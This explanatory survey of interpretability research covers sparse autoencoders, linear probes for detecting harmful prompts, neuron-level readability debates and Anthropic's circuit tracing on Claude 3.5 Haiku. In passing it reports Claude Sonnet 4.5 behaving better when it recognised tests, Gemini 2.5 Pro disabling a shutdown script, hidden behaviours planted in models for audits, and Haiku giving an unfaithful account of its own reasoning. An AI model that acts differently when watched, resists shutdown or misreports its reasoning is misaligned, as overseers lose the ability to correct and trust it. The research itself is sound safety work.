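A linear probe is a much simpler way to look for a concept in a model's activations. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept and fits a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b, that separates them. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels and finds only the concept the researcher chose.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of the two methods on a practical task, recognising prompts with harmful intent. They expected probes based on a few SAE entries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because such probes would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

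The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and 4,046 training prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. Some harmless prompts were deliberately misleading, such as those that only asked for synonyms of words in a harmful request.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on new prompts of the same kind but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

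Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of on the activations themselves. With their original SAE, this lowered the probe's AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent.

The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the entries that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts had contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the main comparison, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

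They were careful not to conclude too much from one task, since "harmful intent" may be a vague category that depends on many features, and even a perfect SAE would then not represent it with a single entry. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find misleading patterns in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results for SAEs misled them several times, and that the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative.

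### Repairs and remaining uses

Some of these problems come from the choice of penalty, which newer SAEs change. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, such as 32, and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs can penalize the number of active entries instead of their size. Neither method trains the SAE to shrink large activations.

However, both tend to produce entries that are active on a large share of all tokens and often make no sense. An average score can hide such entries. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a few unreadable entries do all the reconstruction, while many others each detect one particular pair of words. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommend giving more weight to entries that are active more often. They also found that an extra penalty on very frequent entries removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

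Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by training several lists at once, each contained in the next. The shortest list must rebuild the activations on its own. In the California example, it might have no room for a separate San Francisco entry, so the California entry would have to respond to San Francisco too. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change had made substantial progress on absorption.

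Kantamneni and Engels warn that how well an SAE reconstructs a network's activity may be a poor guide to its performance on practical tasks. The most convincing defence of SAEs is that they can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought to test. For example, a probe for question marks would have worked well too, but the DeepMind researchers had no reason to train one.

Researchers studying why language models make up facts found SAE features that seemed to indicate whether a model had information about a person or thing. Steering with those features could make the model answer "I don't know" to an easy question, or make up an answer to one it would otherwise have declined. The researchers used the SAE to form a hypothesis and steering to test it, so the list of features did not need to be complete or unique.

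### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs in March 2025. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explained the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering. It advises researchers to find a measurable task that stands in for their practical goal and to try the simplest methods first. Nanda, who leads the team, had already begun to change his mind. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

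One reason for the change was disappointment with efforts to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately. The team had spent much of 2024 on this, and in hindsight could not say what a lower error meant unless it was zero. Nanda and colleagues add that the error shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained, so the remainder is not just noise. The team learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

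The models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and sometimes behave in worrying ways. This gave researchers more important things to study but made the models harder to reverse-engineer.

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between just two contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

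In 2024 Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite, that directions calculated from a few example prompts mostly failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet in cases where SAE features succeeded. Which method works better seems to depend on the model and the concept. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge a possible flaw in the 8% figure, though they think it unlikely. The direction might contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour.

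Sometimes the simplest method is to read what a model writes rather than look inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, disabled a script that would have shut it down, DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Once they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Some critics think this approach will discourage important discoveries. One commenter on the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical uses of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues think undirected research takes up too much of the field, but they accept that it may produce the biggest breakthroughs. They say members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do.

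*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. It argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real danger if the task is only to classify prompts, but less so if the task tests understanding, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have given a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a certain behaviour. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) still defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work.

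### Where sparse autoencoders fit in 2026

DeepMind kept using SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour, and in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which also examined Claude Opus 4.5, combines learned features with probes, steering and other methods until it can explain what a model is doing.

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues treated pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches to the field. Their survey still covers SAEs at length, recommends how to use them, and compares them with related methods such as transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Laboratories now seem to use SAEs mainly to find things they had not thought to look for. Once they know what to look for, a probe usually takes fewer resources and is often more accurate.

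## Reading a network's own neurons

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they believe a language model's own neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had earlier studied single neurons at OpenAI, disputed this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the examples that had convinced them neurons were tangled, and that researchers can now understand most neurons without training a second network to untangle them.

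The debate that followed is about whether people can describe what each neuron does and whether those descriptions explain the whole model. These questions are easy to confuse, but even accurate descriptions of every neuron might not explain the model. Most of the new evidence is about single neurons.

### Cats, cars and a V shape

InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. When Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others examined its neurons individually, they found one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a famous example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to seemingly unrelated things.

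Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, could explain why one neuron responded to both cats and cars. The pairing would be arbitrary, since the network could have paired cats with something else and worked almost as well. Studying the neuron would reveal very little until someone had separated the features it combined.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. Cammarata accepts that the neuron responds to cats and cars, but he now says this is because it detects a V shape common to both. He gave this explanation in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which Newsroom America (2026) summarises in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Later neurons could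 then combine the V with signs of fur or headlights to tell a cat from a car.

If this explanation is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes on other objects, and it should respond less to a cat's face if someone edits out the V. Such tests matter because people can usually think of something that two groups of pictures have in common, and a label they choose for that reason may be plausible without being faithful.

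Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored information about cars there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

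Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to arbitrary packing. In this account, a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. One neuron in his essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but each step between them makes sense.

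A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain is weak evidence that a neuron developed that way. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training are a better test. If Cammarata is right, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Arbitrary packing would not require such an intermediate step. He says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

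The neuron's activations remain ambiguous even when we know how it developed. Someone who used it to detect "do it yourself" would still get false alarms from "iy".

Neurons in the deepest layers of InceptionV1 were much harder to interpret than the cat-and-car neuron, and Cammarata recalls finding almost no interpretable ones in the last layer. He blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

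He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons causes tangling, the smallest networks should instead have mixed unrelated things together most often.

This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, though it depends on someone's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. An image classifier is also a favourable case. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, about one for each category it must recognise, while a language model has no comparably short list of things to recognise. But even for another image classifier, AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations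 based on neurons captured less of what the network did, and were harder to understand, than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most.

### Counting the sides of a neuron

The neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

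activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the vector the neuron reads. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so it is close to zero when g · x is well below zero. The first factor works roughly like a gate, and the second helps set the strength and sign:

| g · x | u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. A strong positive activation therefore has the opposite effect to a strong negative one, and the two may occur in different texts. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's "poles" and judges each separately, so a neuron with unrelated functions on its two sides counts as two readable poles.

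In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Because the model has about 1.6 million neurons, the unexplained share would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Earlier estimates were far lower. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model that same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. These studies used different models, tools and standards, so the rise to 90% does not measure how much neurons have changed.

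Cammarata warns against taking his figure too literally, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor might count these as three jobs or, less strictly, as one job covering the *Titanic* and its era. The same neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often active when the next word was "boat". The tool had not detected this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

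When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included the overall estimate because early readers wanted a rough number, but he does not think a single score for a whole network is very important.

### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. This mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large MLP in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token.

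For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the probability the model typically gave the right token would have fallen from about 13.5% (e⁻²) to about 12.8% (e⁻²·⁰⁵⁸).

The experiment shows that most of these activations contribute little to the prediction of any one token. A neuron that is weak for one token may be strong for the next, so the result does not show that 92.2% of the neurons could be removed permanently. The experiment also does not test whether anyone can understand the remaining neurons. Removing the weakest activations disrupts the model much less than removing the same number at random, and a small average change in loss could hide larger damage to rare abilities.

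In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more informative comparison, between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They used grammar tests such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Using 300 pairs of sentences, they ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice and took the top-ranked parts as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they checked whether the model's preference survived when they replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with average values, and whether it disappeared when they removed the circuit itself. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both checks, matching sparse autoencoder features for the same layers.

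Previous comparisons had made neurons look worse than autoencoder features partly because researchers treated each entry of an MLP layer's output vector as a neuron. These entries have no special status, since each one mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, whereas the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Circuits made of output entries had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues also needed a better method of ranking neurons than Integrated Gradients, which still put them somewhat behind the autoencoder features.

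The grammar test shows that small circuits of neurons can control a behaviour. Two hundred neurons can do this even when no one can describe them, though Arora and colleagues did find interpretable groups in another task. One group mapped a city to its state, and steering such groups changed the model's answer.

### Descriptions written by AI agents

Tigges and colleagues also studied what individual neurons do. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use it, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron mainly responded to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

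This way of counting has an advantage over comparing topics, because two texts that look unrelated may activate a neuron for the same reason. But the number of modes depends on how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode, much as Cammarata's estimate depends on what he counts as one job.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Tigges and colleagues scored each description by having another language model use it to predict the neuron's behaviour.

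One task was to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. Random text makes this fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, even the vague description "places in America" would rule out most random passages. Passages about Utah or Denver, Pennsylvania, would be a harder test. Another reason for caution is that Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of sparse autoencoder entries scored well on a similar task even for random transformers, which had learned nothing.

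An accuracy of 95% would also be too low to find rare activations in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it would also flag almost 5,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

A more demanding task was to simulate how strongly the neuron fires at each token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the neuron, which damaged the larger model's predictions, and then substituted the simulated activations. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, which may be less than 73% of the total damage. If a perfect simulation could repair 80% of the total, for example, the simulated activations would have repaired about 58%.

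This is better evidence than the 95%, because a description has to predict the size of an activation closely enough to help the model. Leaving the neuron switched off would score zero, so any description that gave roughly the right activations would beat that baseline. A simple list of keywords would be a harder baseline and would show how much the agents' descriptions add. The test also covers only one neuron at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of small errors in thousands of simulated neurons.

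The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or accidental description would be unlikely to pass this test. But other, very different texts might also activate the same neuron strongly.

These results are all strongest for extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Focusing on extreme activations is therefore reasonable, although weak ones might still matter in combination.

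The choice of text also affects how general the results are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so a method has to work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, and sequences with a new pattern that the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt alone.

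### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires for unrelated texts might still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. They interpreted neurons' output vectors using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. Shone did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

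One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, for example by adding w in one text and subtracting it in another. But the finding suggests that a person who knows what a neuron writes will usually not have to separate two unrelated concepts in a single activation.

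They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Previous work had suggested that each layer might use its own code, which would have required researchers to translate between layers before connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in another.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change a lot of neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so they were still interpretable.

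### Larger models need more neurons

The companion paper's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai checked whether it holds for others by testing 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons they had to keep for each token.

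The share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still much higher:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
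| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the choice of limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss is smaller in absolute terms and therefore stricter. But this seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise.

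The measurement shows that a nearly complete account of one prediction could have hundreds of thousands of parts. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model also form about 41 billion pairs, any of which might interact. The measurement doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, because it doesn't involve descriptions of neurons.

The inneratom-ai group also recalculated the share of neurons that remained in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choice. Counting its neurons raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. By ranking all the neurons together, the group reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

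The router may also make experts' neurons look cleaner. In two other mixture-of-experts models, these neurons' strongest activations fell on a few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on the tokens the router had sent to that expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group had not yet checked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

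### Readable neurons with a crowded channel between them

Even if neurons are free of superposition, they communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that models probably use something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her claim covers well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

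One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In a space of d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d. If k other features of equal strength are active, they therefore interfere with a neuron's reading of one feature by a total of about √(k/d). With 100 other features in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16, or 16% of the feature's own strength. A threshold in the neuron can filter out that much noise. But if the neurons also stored their results in superposition, each layer would add more noise, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile.

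She also thinks the stream needs compression much more. As further evidence, she cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into simpler components. VPD found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. This count depends on whether VPD finds the right components, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the neurons.

Her view may seem inconsistent with the number of facts that language models store, which could exceed their number of neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest a possible explanation. If several general neurons contribute to each fact, a model can reuse them in different combinations, and 1,000 neurons form almost 500,000 pairs.

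Compression in the stream makes it harder to build a complete explanation from individual neurons. A natural way to measure the connection between two neurons is to calculate a "virtual weight", the dot product of the vector that one writes and the vector that the other reads. Because of the compression, this weight can be large even if the two neurons are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that such "interference weights" can suggest a connection between components that are never active together. A researcher with a perfect description of every component could therefore still be wrong about which ones affect each other.

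Turner and colleagues study this problem in a one-layer transformer by measuring how much each weight changes the model's output and whether that change improves or worsens its predictions. Observing which components are active together also helps, but the explanation then depends on the texts researchers happen to use.

### What critics of the essay dispute

According to Newsroom America's summary, several prominent researchers thought the essay overstated the progress it represented. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. The companion paper appeared after he said this, and its experiments partly address his first criticism. They do less to address the second, because they mostly test neurons individually.

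Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay painted an unrealistic picture for the public. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata asks whether a neuron's main function has a short description. ARC requires an explanation to account for how well the network performs, and a short description omits most of the detail needed to calculate that. In the 432-parameter network, researchers found formulas for five neurons but were still far from an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

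Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata said some people had taken his claims too far. He described the news as limited and not a full solution, and said it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Under the pragmatic approach that Nanda favours, neurons would have to be useful for some practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it outputs, sometimes with the help of a Claude agent. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering the models, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods and needed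 no additional training.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of each altered model with those of the original, which gave them a much smaller set of changes to explain. They used the same approach to examine "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hid it.

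## Following single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even a good description of every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a particular answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the best-documented attempt to trace this process in a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model.

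### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input from the residual stream as an MLP layer and predicts what the layer will add to the stream. They used the transcoder's features as parts instead of Haiku's own neurons, because they regarded neurons as typically polysemantic. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it stands in for a step of the computation, including the step's nonlinearity.

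In their "cross-layer" version, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₖ is the stream at layer k, aₖ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer l. Training sets the weights E and D. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and replaces the rest with zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token.

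To explain why Haiku produced one particular token, the researchers took these steps:

1. Run Haiku on the prompt, record how much weight each attention head puts on each position, and hold those weights fixed.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. Wherever its output differs from the real one, add the difference back as an error term, so that the replacement produces exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt.
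3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each arrow shows the direct effect of one node on another. This is an attribution graph.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. Change some of these groups in Haiku itself and see whether the effects match the graph.

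Pruning is essential because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### Making the model linear for one prompt

Once the attention weights are fixed, along with the rescaling step in each layer, one feature can affect another only through additions and multiplications by constants. The total input to feature t, before its threshold, is then a plain sum:

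input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ + (contributions from tokens and error terms)

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Each term in the sum is one arrow in the graph. Keane used a similar method on the 432-parameter network, where every step became linear once he knew which neurons were active.

An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at an earlier word, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on that word and otherwise passes the feature on unchanged. The feature contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If we doubled its activation, the graph would predict a contribution of 3.2. But in the real model, the change might also raise the head's attention to the word, and if it rose to 0.9, the contribution would be 3.6. On another prompt, the head might put only 0.1 of its attention on the word, and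 the feature, with its original activation of 2, would contribute only 0.2.

The graph therefore shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt". The graph showed that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier, but not that an attention head had attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the text around option B, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

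Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed in the interventions too, so these experiments cannot detect effects that depend on a change in attention.

Graphs for different prompts are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promoted the word did so only in some contexts. This feature splitting, which also affects sparse autoencoders, makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

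### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly without writing out any steps. Its graph contains two main paths, which work in parallel:

| Path | What it takes from the two numbers | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | About 36 and about 60 | "Add something near 36 to something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

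Together these are enough. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, since 85 is seven away.

The middle step is necessary because of how features work. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Before its threshold, it can only add a contribution p from the first number to a contribution q from the second. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

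If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs intermediate features that respond to narrower combinations, such as 6 and 9, before it can recognise a sum. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table features, and they work much like the AND neuron described earlier.

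The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. But when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, Haiku answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiments are better evidence for two separate paths than for an exact account of the arithmetic.

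The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts that did not look like sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the label correctly describes what the feature does, because the label came from a different kind of text.

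Addition features are unusually easy to label, since the researchers could plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they first labelled the features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they thought the 6-and-9 feature detected sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so errors in the labels of refusal features would be much harder to find.

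When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same two paths as before, and not the school method. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Haiku's plausible explanation was therefore unfaithful even on a two-digit sum, and the same problem affects longer written reasoning.

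### What each graph costs and leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers say their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind simple responses.

A trained person could often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the interventions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a figure of a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph explains one token. If every token in a 300-token answer needed its own graph, reading them would take 300 to 600 hours, or about two to four months of full-time work. Many tokens would not be interesting enough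 to need a graph, but prompts in practice are also much longer.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a much-studied open model, would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end chip. Researchers need to do this only once per model and can then make as many graphs as they like.

The error terms show how much is missing. For Haiku, the largest transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7% on a normalised scale. These errors compound along a path. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input to every node, they supply only 64% of the influence two steps back (0.8 × 0.8). In one graph for a smaller, 18-layer model, features accounted for 80% of the important inputs, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt.

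Some cases are worse than these averages. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained few texts like this request. Anyone studying how a model handles attempts to get around its safeguards would need explanations for such inputs.

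A graph can also misdescribe the steps it does include. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other. If the underlying model works that way, the simpler graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

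The evidence for the graphs is moderately good. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonable a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. In the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they saw the results of the interventions, so they could not fit their explanation to the results. However, the researchers typically tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their technique also guaranteed that certain direct effects would match the graph, so some of the agreement was automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's final output.

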